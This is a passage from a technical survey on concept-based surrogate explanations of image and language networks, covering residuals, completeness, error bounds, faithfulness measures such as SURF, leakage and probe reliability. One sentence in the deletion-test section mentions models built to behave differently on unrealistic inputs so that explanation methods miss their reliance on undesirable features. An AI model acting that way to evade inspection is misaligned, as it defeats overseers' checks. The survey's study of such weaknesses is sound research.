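2. For the other images, the engineer subtracts the expert's output from the network's and retrains the network's last few layers to predict the difference.
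3. The retrained network becomes the next one to explain, and the procedure repeats. It stops when the experts cover at least 90% of the images, or when the accuracy of the part left over falls below 70%.

For the bay-breasted warbler, a solid belly pattern appeared only in the first expert's rules, a multicoloured back only in the second's, and grey legs only in the fourth's. On CUB, six experts covered 95% of the test photographs and were right on 91% of those, while the original network was right on 92% of all photographs. The two accuracies aren't directly comparable, because the photographs left over were the hardest and the original network also did badly on them. When the final leftover network handled the remaining 5%, overall accuracy was 90%. A person can read each expert's rules, but the selector is a neural network, so it remains unclear why a photograph goes to one expert rather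 than another.

De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*, treat the number of experts and the type of formula as separate choices. In one version, the user lists the operations they understand, such as addition and multiplication, and a search procedure builds formulas from only those. De Santis and colleagues also prove that enough linear experts can approximate any continuous function, though the number may be large. Their error bound for M linear experts over n concepts shrinks in proportion to M^(−2/n), so halving it takes 2^(n/2) times as many experts, or 32 times as many with ten concepts. Functions that are close to linear need far fewer experts.

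These models learn from true labels, and their selector takes the whole input, not only the concept values. De Santis and colleagues consider the prediction transparent because the selected formula uses only concepts. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, disagree about a similar model, in which a network picks one of several rules. They count the choice of rule as extra information that people can't interpret. An extreme case supports them. If one expert always predicts "woodpecker" and another always predicts "duck", the selector alone determines the prediction, and the concepts in the formulas have no effect. The selector of Ghosh and colleagues is less open to this objection because it takes only the concept values as input.

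### Learning the concepts with the surrogate

All of these forms start from concept values produced by another procedure. *SurroCBM* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) learns the concepts and the prediction from them together, without concept labels. An encoder turns an image into a few numbers, which serve as the concept values, and a decoder turns them back into an image. For each classifier being explained, a mask selects the concepts the surrogate may use, and a soft decision tree predicts the classifier's output from them. Each branch of the tree tests a weighted sum of concept values.

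Training minimises three losses together: the decoder's error in rebuilding the picture, the gap between the trees' predictions and the classifiers' outputs, and a penalty for complexity, including concepts that vary together, masks that keep many concepts, and large trees. Because the encoder reads the picture itself, the method works even if the engineer can only query the network. For the same reason, it provides no evidence that the network represents these concepts internally.

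Pan and colleagues also use the decoder to generate extra training data. They choose values for the concepts that matter to a classifier, vary the others at random, and generate the matching pictures. They then train the surrogate on the classifier's outputs for these pictures, much as TREPAN did with its generated inputs.

The SurroCBM paper tests the method on pictures of three-digit numbers using the digits 0, 1 and 5. Concepts were named by changing their values and seeing how the generated picture changed. One concept, for example, controlled the third digit. For a classifier that checked whether the last two digits were the same, the mask kept only the concepts for those two digits. A tree with eight nodes then reached 88.2% accuracy, which rose to 94.5% after training on generated pictures. A classifier that added up all three digits was much harder to imitate. Its tree had 27 nodes,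 and accuracy rose from 51.6% to 73.2%. Concepts are also easy to name in these pictures, because little varies besides the digits.

### The unexplained residual

When the concepts don't predict the output well enough, an engineer can add a residual, a second model that takes the activations as input and adds its own score to that of q. Yuksekgonul and colleagues first fitted the concept-based classifier, then froze it and trained a linear residual on the activations to correct its predictions. The table shows some of the results, with accuracy in the first two rows and the ranking score described earlier in the last two.

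| Dataset | Original model | Concepts only | With residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (everyday objects) | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 |
| CUB (birds) | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

In a surrogate, the residual would raise fidelity in the same way. Its ideal value is r(x) = f(x) − q(p(x)), and therefore

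q(p(x)) + r(x) = f(x),

whatever q is. Even a q that gave every photograph the same score would reach perfect fidelity. In the woodpecker example, a residual of 1.1 brings the total to the network's 2.4, but nobody knows any more than before about where the 1.1 comes from. An engineer should therefore report fidelity without the residual.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that their residual changed the answer only when the concept-based classifier was wrong, but they warned that the residual could dominate when the concepts are insufficient. Debot and Marra propose checking this directly by replacing the residual with a value that doesn't depend on the input and counting how often the model's answer stays the same. Existing models trained only for accuracy did poorly on this test. Penalizing differences between the answers with the original and replaced residuals during training made the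 models rely more on their concepts.

The residual can be large even when no concept is missing. Suppose the network outputs "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. The two concepts fully determine the output, but no weighted sum of them separates the four possible cases correctly. Debot and Marra point out that a linear q would need the residual here even though the vocabulary is sufficient. A small decision tree could predict the output from the two concepts alone.

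Newer concept bottleneck models are designed to limit the residual's influence. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes switching the residual off at random during training, so that the model uses it mainly for classes the concepts can't predict. In that design, the residual stays the same when a person corrects a concept. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead models the concepts and the residual jointly, so that correcting a concept also updates the residual.

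Removing the residual entirely can reduce a language model's performance. In an experiment in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a model without a residual scored about 0.31 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, compared with 0.36 for the version with one. Concepts accounted for 100% of the internal state of the model without a residual, but only because the design allowed nothing else to contribute.

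### Completeness

To tell a missing concept from a weak q, an engineer can ask how well the best possible function of the concept values would do. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, call this completeness and define it as

(A_concepts − A_chance) / (A_network − A_chance).

A_network is the network's accuracy and A_chance is the accuracy of random guessing. A_concepts is the best accuracy possible when the concept values alone are converted back into activations and passed through the rest of the network. If A_network is 90%, A_chance is 50% and A_concepts is 80%, completeness is (80 − 50)/(90 − 50), or 0.75. In practice, Yeh and colleagues trained a small neural network with 500 hidden units to do the conversion. This small network doesn't need to be readable, because it only tests whether the concept values contain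 the information. If completeness is high but a linear q matches the original network poorly, a more flexible q may help. If completeness is low, the vocabulary or the probes probably need improvement.

Completeness is measured for a whole set of concepts. Yeh and colleagues give the example of m independent concepts, each present with a 50% chance, and a network that answers "yes" when an odd number of them are present. All m concepts together have a completeness of 1. If any one is removed, the rest give no information about the answer, and completeness falls to 0. To divide the credit among the concepts, Yeh and colleagues use Shapley values, which average how much completeness a concept adds to every possible set of the others.

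This definition counts correct answers, so it doesn't directly test whether the concepts can reproduce the network's own answers. Kůr and colleagues instead measure how well the concept values recover the network's outputs. They also prove a bound on the error for methods that can turn concept values back into activations, such as matrix factorisation and sparse autoencoders.

### Bounding the error

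Split the network into a first part, which produces activations z from an input, and a head g, which turns z into the output f(x) = g(z). An encoder E computes the concept values E(z), and a decoder D uses them to build approximate activations D(E(z)). Passing these through the head gives a surrogate without any further fitting, with q(v) = g(D(v)). Kůr and colleagues define three errors, each a root-mean-square average over inputs:

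- reconstruction error (RE), the distance between z and D(E(z));
- fidelity error (FE), the distance between f(x) and g(D(E(z)));
- completeness error (CE), the distance between f(x) and the prediction of the best possible function of E(z).

The best possible function can't do worse than g(D(v)), which is one of the candidates, so CE ≤ FE.

The other half of the bound depends on how strongly the head amplifies differences. A head has Lipschitz constant L if, for any two activations z and z′,

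‖g(z) − g(z′)‖ ≤ L ‖z − z′‖.

Setting z′ = D(E(z)) shows that the output error for any single input is at most L times its reconstruction error. Squaring both sides, averaging over inputs and taking the square root gives FE ≤ L × RE. Together,

CE ≤ FE ≤ L × RE.

With a Lipschitz constant of 2 and a reconstruction error of 0.3, neither the fidelity error nor the completeness error can exceed 0.6. Both are zero if the reconstruction is perfect, but they can also be zero when the decoder loses a lot of detail, as long as the head doesn't use that detail.

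This is why the bound tends to be loose. Kůr and colleagues tested it on ResNet-50, an image classifier, with five ways of discovering concepts and with 5, 25 or 50 concepts. The fidelity error was about a quarter of the bound just before the final layer and about a tenth at an earlier point. Most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that had little effect on the output. At the earlier point, errors in different parts of the image also partly cancelled when the head averaged over them. The first inequality was much tighter. Kůr and colleagues trained other functions to predict the network's output from the same concept values, and these reduced the error by at most about 9%.

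The bound doesn't apply directly to a surrogate like CME, whose probes have no decoder. It also doesn't show what the concepts mean. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* demonstrates this with random directions in place of concept vectors. Suppose the activations vary in only m independent ways and the head is linear. Measuring an activation along m random directions gives m equations with m unknowns, which almost always have exactly one solution. The measurements therefore determine the activation and the network's scores. The function from measurements to scores is linear, so a weighted sum of meaningless "concepts" could reproduce the scores perfectly. If an engineer labelled one of these directions "red head", the fidelity and completeness would stay perfect, and only a comparison with the photographs would reveal the mistake.

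## Measuring how faithful a surrogate is

A weighted sum of random directions can reproduce a network's scores, so matching outputs isn't enough to show that a surrogate is faithful. An engineer also has to check whether the explanation shown to the user leads to the network's outputs, and whether each concept value measures the concept it is named after. These checks have to be separate because a surrogate can pass either one and fail the other.

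### Deletion tests

Many papers on concept discovery check an explanation by deletion. The explanation ranks concepts by their importance to a class. The researcher deletes them from an input one at a time, most important first, and records how fast the network's score for the class falls. A steep fall counts as evidence that the explanation identifies the concepts the network uses.

The methods differ in what they delete. ACE, an early discovery method that clusters pieces of images, paints the relevant pixels grey. CRAFT sets the concept's value to zero, rebuilds the activations from the remaining values, and passes them through the rest of the network. Other methods fill the deleted region with plausible background, or set the network's own weights for the concept to zero.

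*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) argues against trusting these tests, partly because nobody knows how to delete a concept cleanly. Deleting "red head" should remove only the redness, but covering the head with a grey patch also removes its shape and adds a grey object. Setting the concept's value to zero has the same problem if zero doesn't mean "absent", or if the change affects other concepts. Averaging over the values the concept could plausibly take given the rest of the picture would be more accurate, but this takes a lot of computation when there are many dimensions. An earlier version of the work, *Towards Spatially-Aware and Optimally Faithful Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar, Dalal and Ahuja, 2025), found that the deletion score does depend on how the researcher deletes the concept.

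The other reason is that deletion produces inputs unlike any the network has seen. A photograph of a woodpecker with a grey square over its head is unrealistic, and a network's response to it may have little to do with how it handles real photographs. Researchers have built models that behave differently on unrealistic inputs, which hid the models' reliance on undesirable features from explanation methods. The problem is smaller when the deletion happens just before the final layer, because the scores depend linearly on the activations there.

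Even a perfect deletion test wouldn't check whether the values and importances shown to the user add up to anything like the network's score. A steep fall in the score suggests only that the top-ranked concepts matter.

### The SURF measure

The alternative is to calculate an output from the explanation and compare it with the network's. Zhang and colleagues' test of ICE and Yeh and colleagues' completeness measure both do this by rebuilding the activations from the concept values. Kumar and Ahuja object that both measures ignore the importances the explanation assigns to concepts and check only one class per input, and that no user could do the rebuilding mentally. These objections apply when researchers use the measures to show that an explanation is faithful, but not when they use completeness to check a vocabulary.

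Kumar and Ahuja's own measure, SURF (short for "surrogate faithfulness"), takes its form from the network's final layer. In most classifiers, this layer computes the score of class i as a weighted sum of the activations h, plus a constant. Leaving out the constant and writing wᵢ for the weights,

yᵢ = h · wᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖ × (h · wᵢ/‖wᵢ‖).

The part in brackets measures how far h extends in one particular direction, as a concept value does, and ‖wᵢ‖ acts as the importance of that direction. SURF keeps this form but uses the concepts from the explanation. If the explanation gives class i the concept values c₁, …, c_K, with importances α₁, …, α_K, the surrogate's score is

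ŷᵢ = α₁c₁ + α₂c₂ + … + α_K c_K.

SURF doesn't fit anything to the network's outputs, so a bad explanation can't be rescued by training.

It then measures two errors. The score error is the average of |yᵢ − ŷᵢ| over all inputs and all classes. For the probability error, SURF converts both sets of scores into probabilities p and p̂ and averages

½ × (|p₁ − p̂₁| + |p₂ − p̂₂| + …)

over the inputs. This is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. If the network gives "woodpecker" 90% and "duck" 10%, and the surrogate gives 60% and 40%, the probability error is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3.

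Score error and probability error make up for each other's weaknesses. Scores have no fixed scale, so a score error of 3 may be large for one network and small for another. Averaging over many classes also dilutes an error on the class that matters most. Probabilities always lie between 0 and 1, but the top class dominates them, so they can hide large errors in the scores of the other classes.

There is no set of explanations with known faithfulness on which to test such a measure, so Kumar and Ahuja made three whose order of faithfulness is known in advance. The perfect explanation uses the final layer's weights as its concepts and importances. The second keeps those concepts but assigns random importances, and the third makes both random. A sound measure should rate them in that order. The network was a ResNet-50 trained to recognise the 101 kinds of object in Caltech-101. The table shows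 how often each measure's surrogate chose the same top class as the network.

| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues' | 9.02% | 9.02% | 97.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues' | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| SURF | 100% | 97.5% | 1.3% |

Yeh and colleagues' measure gave the perfect explanation a far lower score than the random one. Computing it requires training about a million parameters, so the score depends on that training as well as on the explanation. With a different training loss, both explanations scored about 6%, which is no better. Zhang and colleagues' measure detected random concepts but not random importances, because it doesn't use importances.

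SURF's row shows that agreement on the top class is a weak test. With random importances, the surrogate still chose the right class 97.5% of the time, but the probability error rose from 0 to 0.862, almost as high as the 0.883 for a fully random explanation.

The check somewhat favours SURF, since the perfect explanation is by definition the final layer and SURF has the same form as that layer. But it does show that SURF penalises randomness, a minimum requirement that one of the two older measures failed completely and the other in part.

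### Seven discovery methods compared

Kumar and Ahuja used SURF to compare seven methods that discover concepts without labels: ICE, CRAFT, sparse autoencoders, ConceptSHAP (the discovery method of Yeh and colleagues), CDISCO, MCD and HU-MCD. CDISCO uses a standard matrix decomposition. MCD represents a concept by several directions instead of one, and HU-MCD is a variant of MCD that first cuts images into objects. Each method could use five concepts per output.

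The first two columns of results below are for the object classifier. The others are for a network that predicts attributes of celebrity faces, such as whether the person wears glasses, and for one that estimates a person's age. A dash means the method doesn't work with that network or task.

| Method | Top class matched | Probability error | Attribute accuracy | Age error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
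| CDISCO | 0.2% | 0.932 | 50.7% | 32.6 |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.3% | 0.882 | 51.0% | – |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 | 19.6% | – |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 | 76.1% | – |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 | 96.6% | – |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 | – | – |
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.195 | 81.9% | 3.67 |

ICE matched the network's top class on 98.9% of the pictures, yet its probability error was 0.628. Suppose the network gives "chair" a probability of 95%, while the surrogate gives it 32% and spreads the rest thinly over the other hundred classes. Both rank "chair" first, but the probability error is 0.63. A user reading the explanation would understand why "chair" came first but not why the network gave it such a high probability.

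Sparse autoencoders had the lowest error on objects (0.195) and ages, but MCD did better on facial attributes. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven methods is faithful, although how much error is acceptable depends on the use. The ICE result is consistent with the small loss of accuracy that Zhang and colleagues reported, because they allowed 30 or more concepts per class and let the rest of the network do the calculation, whereas SURF tests the five concepts and importances as a user would see them.

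Kumar and Ahuja suggest two causes for the errors. First, most of the methods find the concepts for a class using only pictures of that class. The concepts for "chair" may therefore describe chairs well, but the surrogate also has to give a duck a low "chair" score, and the search used no pictures of ducks. Second, most of the methods look for concepts that reproduce the activations rather than the scores. ICE, MCD and HU-MCD can account for the full score only by adding a residual, which the user doesn't see.

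Adding concepts didn't reliably help. CDISCO, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and ICE barely improved with more concepts, or got worse on at least one of the two errors. Sparse autoencoders improved at first and then fluctuated. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily before levelling off, which gives a natural place to stop adding concepts. Researchers had mostly picked round numbers of concepts, such as 10 for ICE and 25 for CRAFT.

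A search that optimises the scores directly does better. The 2025 version of the work included such a method, and Kumar and colleagues reported errors at least 30% lower than those of the best earlier method. However, SURF doesn't test whether people can recognise the resulting concepts, which an engineer needs as well as a low error.

SURF covers only the final layer, where scores are a weighted sum of activations. It therefore can't evaluate concepts from the middle of a network, or a surrogate like CME whose probes take input from several layers. The two error measures still work for any surrogate whose q produces a score for every class, as logistic regression does.

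### Fidelity on unfamiliar data

All of these percentages depend on the inputs used to measure them. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) defines fidelity as agreement over a stated distribution of inputs, which can differ from the one used to fit the surrogate. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* separates agreement on a finite set of points from equality on every possible input. Nearly all published figures for concept-based surrogates are for agreement on a finite set, and the test images usually come from the same collection as the training images.

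This means a surrogate can be right for the wrong reason. Suppose every woodpecker in the collection is on a tree trunk. A q that relies on "tree trunk" and a q that relies on "chisel bill" will have the same fidelity, whichever concept the network uses. Their predictions will differ only when there is a photo of a woodpecker somewhere else, such as at a bird feeder.

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small language models on strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep, and tested whether the models could predict the right closing bracket. The models were almost perfect on new strings, including ones with nesting patterns they hadn't seen, and about 75% accurate on strings nested more deeply than in training.

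Friedman and colleagues then simplified the attention mechanism, the part of the network that finds the matching opening bracket. They kept only the few directions along which its internal values varied most in a sample of training strings. With four directions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns, but it diverged considerably on unfamiliar ones, where the original was still almost perfect. The simplified values seemed to capture coarse facts, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but lose finer ones the network needed in harder cases.

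A simplification can also make the network look more accurate than it is. Another simplification made the network attend only to the bracket it already weighted most. The simplified network matched the original except on deeply nested strings, where it was right slightly more often.

The pattern held for somewhat larger networks, which Friedman and colleagues trained on Java functions to predict the next character of code. The simplified versions matched these networks less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was widest where the network had to repeat a name from earlier in the function. Simplifying one attention component reduced agreement on such names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. But Java functions with deeper nesting showed no visible gap, so unfamiliar data doesn't always make the match worse.

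These networks were small, and the simplifications didn't use named concepts, but the likely cause also applies to concept-based surrogates. Fitting a simple model to familiar data preserves what varies most in that data, but a feature that rarely matters there can determine the network's output on other data.

Later work on sparse autoencoders reports similar results. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) cites reports that their features do worse on unfamiliar data than dense baselines, which don't break activations down into sparse concepts. Researchers have tried retraining the autoencoder on the new data, giving rare examples more weight, and adding capacity for what it had missed. The paper's own method adjusts only the decoder and leaves the network and encoder unchanged. All these remedies require someone to notice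 that the data has changed.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that, in safety checks, a mechanism missing from a simplified model may still exist in the network, because two networks can give the same outputs through different internal calculations. If q gives "tree trunk" no weight, the engineer has learned that the surrogate doesn't need tree trunks on the data tested. To find out whether the network uses them, the engineer has to change the concept in the input and see whether the output changes.

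### Random concepts as a baseline

Accuracy does not show whether a concept value measures the concept it is named after. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) calls an input-to-concept function faithful if it predicts the true concept values as well as possible on the data the model is meant for. This definition deliberately leaves out the final answer.

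Schmalwasser and colleagues begin their case against accuracy with random directions. If activations lie on a flat surface and vary in only m independent ways, m random measurements determine them. They extend this argument to curved surfaces using the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which implies that enough random measurements approximately preserve all distances between activations. The number needed grows in proportion to m but only with the logarithm of the number of activations, so a layer with thousands of activations may need far fewer random "concepts" than that. A flexible enough classifier can then recover the activations from these measurements and process them as the original network would have. The extension depends on the activations lying close to such a surface, which studies of common networks support but which may not hold everywhere.

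Experiments supported the theory. Schmalwasser and colleagues replaced the concepts in a post-hoc concept bottleneck model with random directions and trained only the final classifier. On CIFAR-100, accuracy approached that of the network without a bottleneck as they added random directions. Models with real concepts did only marginally better than models with the same number of random directions. Results were similar on CUB and two other datasets.

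Random concepts can score well when the final classifier is trained, because it can find weights that turn the random measurements back into useful ones. SURF gave random concepts a very low rating because it uses the importances as given, so random concepts produce random scores. A surrogate like CME also has a trained q, so its fidelity needs a baseline. The engineer can replace the probes with an equal number of random directions, refit q, and measure fidelity again. Only the difference between the two results is evidence for the named concepts.

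### Probes trained on other images

Probes trained on a separate collection such as Broden may fail on the network's own images. Schmalwasser and colleagues adapt a bound from the theory of domain adaptation to estimate this risk. In simplified form,

error on the task's images ≤ error on the collection's images + ½ d + s + λ.

Here d measures how different the two sets of images are, s allows for the limited number of samples, and λ is the combined error of the best single probe for both sets. If "striped" means the same thing in both sets, λ should be close to zero. For a fixed type of probe and number of images, s is constant, so d is the main term to check.

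The engineer can estimate d without any concept labels for the task. This requires training a classifier to tell from the activations which set an image came from. If it is wrong on a share ε of test images, then

d ≈ 2(1 − 2ε).

If the classifier can only guess, ε is 0.5 and d is 0. If it is always right, d is 2 and the bound allows an error of up to 100%. The bound is therefore more useful for comparing collections than for guaranteeing a probe's accuracy. The estimated d correlated at more than 0.9 with the actual loss of probe accuracy on generated pictures, and at more than 0.85 when Schmalwasser and colleagues moved probes between CUB and Broden.

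The generated pictures came from Elements, a dataset in which every object has a shape, a colour and a texture. The network had learned to recognise objects in pictures that contained several, and the new task was to sort pictures of single objects into 36 classes. Because the dataset includes the true concepts and the correct rule from concepts to classes, Schmalwasser and colleagues tested each set of probes both by training a classifier on the concept values, as is usual, and by applying the correct rule to them.

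| Training data for the probes | Concept accuracy | Trained classifier | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task's own images | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Images unlike the task's | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task images, 25% random label noise | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Task images, labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
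| Task images, labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Task images, labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained classifier was right 99–100% of the time in every row, but when the probes were trained on dissimilar images, such as abstract patterns, the correct rule was right only 21% of the time. The trained classifier must therefore have used the values in some other way, so it would have been misleading to read its weights as statements about stripes and colours.

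Average concept accuracy is not a reliable guide either. In the second row it was 70%, yet the correct rule worked almost perfectly. Those probes pointed in nearly the right directions, so probably only their cutoffs between "yes" and "no" were off. With Grounding DINO's labels, concept accuracy was 85%, but the correct rule did little better than guessing. The detector often missed concepts in these artificial pictures. Since each picture lacks most concepts, a probe that usually answers "no" can be right most of the time and still be useless.

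### Random and systematic label errors

The rows with imperfect labels show something less obvious. Random noise in a quarter of the labels did almost no harm, while errors made by vision-language models did a lot. Schmalwasser and colleagues explain this by looking at what a linear probe learns from wrong labels. Once training on those labels has finished, they ask whether the true labels would still push the probe's weights in some direction. For a standard probe, that push is proportional to

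average of (given label − true label) × activations.

If the errors are unrelated to the activations, positive and negative terms cancel and the average is close to zero, so the true labels would have led to the same probe. If a model labels every picture of water "boat", the errors always occur together with the activations for water, so the terms add up and the probe learns to detect water.

If 25% of yes-or-no labels are flipped at random, an ideal probe will predict 0.75 where the concept is present and 0.25 where it is absent. These predictions are less confident than they should be, but rounding at 0.5 still gives the right answers. More data helps with random errors, but it only makes the probe reproduce systematic errors more confidently.

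Schmalwasser and colleagues propose measuring both the size of the label errors and their correlation with the activations. The errors of CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO all correlated significantly with the activations, on both Elements and the 50 CUB concepts tested. But the correlation was a poor guide to choosing a labelling model. Grounding DINO had the lowest, and so best, average correlation, at 0.142, compared with 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, but the probes trained on its labels did by far the worst when combined with the correct rule. Both measures also need true concept labels. An engineer who has labelled a few hundred images to calculate them may learn more by testing the probes on those images and looking separately at the results for images that contain the concept.

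### Leakage

An accurate probe can still leak, meaning that its value carries information beyond the concept that helps to predict the output. For example, a probe for "red head" might give about 0.95 for red-headed woodpeckers and about 0.80 for cardinals. Both values round to the correct "yes", but q can use the difference to tell the two birds apart. In the Elements experiment, even probes that made no errors leaked by one measure, because the trained classifier exploited information beyond the concepts.

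Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines two forms using mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let C be the true value of a concept, Ĉ the predicted value, and Y the answer. There is task leakage if

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

so that the prediction reveals more about the answer than the concept itself does. There is inter-concept leakage if the predicted value of one concept reveals more about another concept than its true value would. For a surrogate, Y is the network's output, so task leakage raises fidelity. It does so without making the explanation any more correct.

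Researchers have mostly treated leakage as a defect, for three reasons. A user who sees "red head: 0.95" can't reconstruct the reasoning if the second decimal place identifies the species. Concept edits may have unpredictable effects, because replacing a value also overwrites any other information it carried. And the hidden information may be a spurious cue that fails on new data. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes the simplest remedy, which is to round every concept value to yes or no before q receives it. Rounding removes the decimals that carry hidden information, but it also removes any information about the probe's uncertainty.

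Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't reduce accuracy. Debole and colleagues detect it by training one linear classifier on the true concept values and another on the predicted ones. If the second classifier is more accurate, the predicted values must contain extra information. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, estimate this extra information directly. They tested their measure mainly on artificial data and found that its stability depended on the type of classifier used for the estimate.

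*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a blunter test, which shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the model. A label such as "red head" then has no relation to the picture, so if the retrained model is still accurate, its accuracy can't come from the concepts. The paper also finds that a label-free concept bottleneck model, which gets its concept labels from CLIP, leaks strongly because its classifier predicts the class from the exact concept values. An engineer can apply the shuffling test to a surrogate by shuffling the concept labels, refitting the probes and q, and measuring how much fidelity remains.

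A model can have a low leakage score because it doesn't use its concepts to predict the label. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs of concept bottleneck model, with one run of each. An energy-based model had a task leakage of 0.0017, compared with 0.0523 for a standard bottleneck model and 0.1084 for the worst of the four. But the energy-based model predicts the label directly from the image, so it could do this without hidden information in its concept values.

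### The case for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that the usual view of leakage ignores how rarely people know or label every concept a task requires. If nobody has labelled "scales", a model restricted to the labelled concepts can't recognise reptiles reliably, however pure its concept values are. An accurate model has to get the missing information another way, such as through leakage.

He calls leakage benign when it meets two conditions. Each concept's representation must contain a part that stands for the concept, which a person can edit, and a residual part R that holds the rest. The residuals together must supply the information about the answer that the input X contains and the labelled concepts C don't:

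I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C).

The editable part must also contain the information a concept provides about the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga encourages this by adding a term to the training loss that measures the model's error when all of its concepts are set to their true values.

Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on CUB with only 22 of the usual 112 concepts. One model had 500 extra unlabelled units beside the concepts, so it could leak freely. The other learned its classifier from the true concept values and had very little leakage. The leaky model identified 73.31% of the birds correctly and the other identified 47.61%, although they predicted the concepts almost equally well. He also compared the five largest weights for each species. The two models shared an average of 4.31 of the five, compared with 4.45 for two non-leaky models that differed only in their random starting values. Without the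 extra training term, the overlap fell to 2.01.

These results are good evidence against the frequent criticism that leakage necessarily makes a model uninterpretable or impossible to correct, but they don't show that leakage is harmless. Espinosa Zarlenga agrees that some leaky models hardly respond to concept edits when concepts are missing, and that hidden information may include spurious cues, though he considers that a problem of neural networks in general. The comparison of weights is also limited to the five largest. The leaky model's advantage of almost 26 percentage points must have come largely from information outside the 22 concepts, and no one can tell what that information was.

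The defence is strongest for a model that people will use to classify birds, because they need its answers to be accurate. A surrogate is meant to help an engineer understand a network that already supplies the answers. If the surrogate matches those answers using information outside its named concepts, the engineer learns too little about the network and may wrongly believe the concepts are sufficient. Low fidelity would be more useful, because it would prompt a search for the missing concept.

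To see how much a surrogate depends on such information, an engineer can round the concept values, refit q and compare the fidelity before and after. The comparison is rough because part of any drop in fidelity may come from losing legitimate differences of degree, such as a head that is only partly red. Rounded values can also leak information if the probe's errors follow a pattern, for instance if it wrongly outputs "yes" for one species.

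## Checking whether a network uses concepts as intended

Suppose an engineer wants a bird classifier to recognise the red-headed woodpecker by its head and bill, and not by the tree trunk behind it. To check this, the engineer has to ask three questions:

- Can a probe read the concept from the network's activations?
- Does the surrogate's rule use the concept as specified?
- Does the network's output change when the concept changes and everything else stays the same?

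If no probe can detect "red head" at any layer, the network probably doesn't use the concept, though a better probe might find it. Even if a probe can detect the concept and the rule looks sensible, the engineer still has to change the concept to find out whether the network uses it.

### CME on shapes and birds

Kazhdan and colleagues found that CME's surrogate agreed with the shape network on 100% of the dSprites test pictures and with the shape-and-size network on 99.3%. The probes read only the relevant concepts well (shape for the first network, shape and size for the second), and the decision trees used only those concepts.

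Both networks pass the check, as expected, because they were right on every test picture. The experiment shows that CME can confirm correct use of concepts. Showing that CME can also detect incorrect use would require it to find a fault deliberately introduced into a network.

On CUB, the surrogate agreed with the network on only 74.4% of photographs. The concept bottleneck model classified 75.7% of photographs correctly, compared with 82.7% for the ordinary network. Kazhdan and colleagues concluded that the concepts a model can learn from this dataset can't fully account for the network's accuracy, so the network must also use information other than the 112 listed concepts.

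However, misread concepts also lower fidelity. CME misread at least four concepts on a quarter of the photographs. If the network used only the 112 concepts, and the surrogate matched it on every photograph with fewer than four misread concepts and on no others, fidelity would be 75%, almost exactly the measured figure. The real mismatches are unlikely to follow this pattern exactly. Comparing fidelity on photographs with few and with many misread concepts would show how much of the gap comes from the probes.

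The bottleneck model is better evidence, because it learned the concepts from the full training set and still fell seven percentage points short. But Kazhdan and colleagues used the version whose two halves learn in sequence. In Koh and colleagues' original experiments, the jointly trained version was only 2.4 points less accurate than an ordinary network. Leakage may explain some of that accuracy, so this comparison is inconclusive too. The network probably uses information outside the list, since nothing in its training prevented this, but a fidelity of 74.4% doesn't show how much.

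### Written specifications

An engineer can check a small decision tree by reading it. For larger models, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, proposed writing the requirements in a formal language that a computer can check. One of their examples is

predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears.

One example requirement is that whenever the network predicts "truck", the concept "wheels" should be stronger than the concept "ears". Another is that the network should predict "truck" or "car" for a picture with metal and wheels but no ears. A picture counts as having a concept if that concept is stronger than every concept on a comparison list, which usually contains only irrelevant concepts.

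Mangal and colleagues use CLIP to measure the strength of a concept in the target network's activations, z, without human concept labels. For the concept "wheels", they average CLIP's representations of several captions that mention wheels, which gives a direction t. They then fit a matrix M and an offset d so that, for each training picture, Mz + d is as close as possible to CLIP's representation of the picture. The strength of "wheels" is the cosine of the angle between Mz + d and t.

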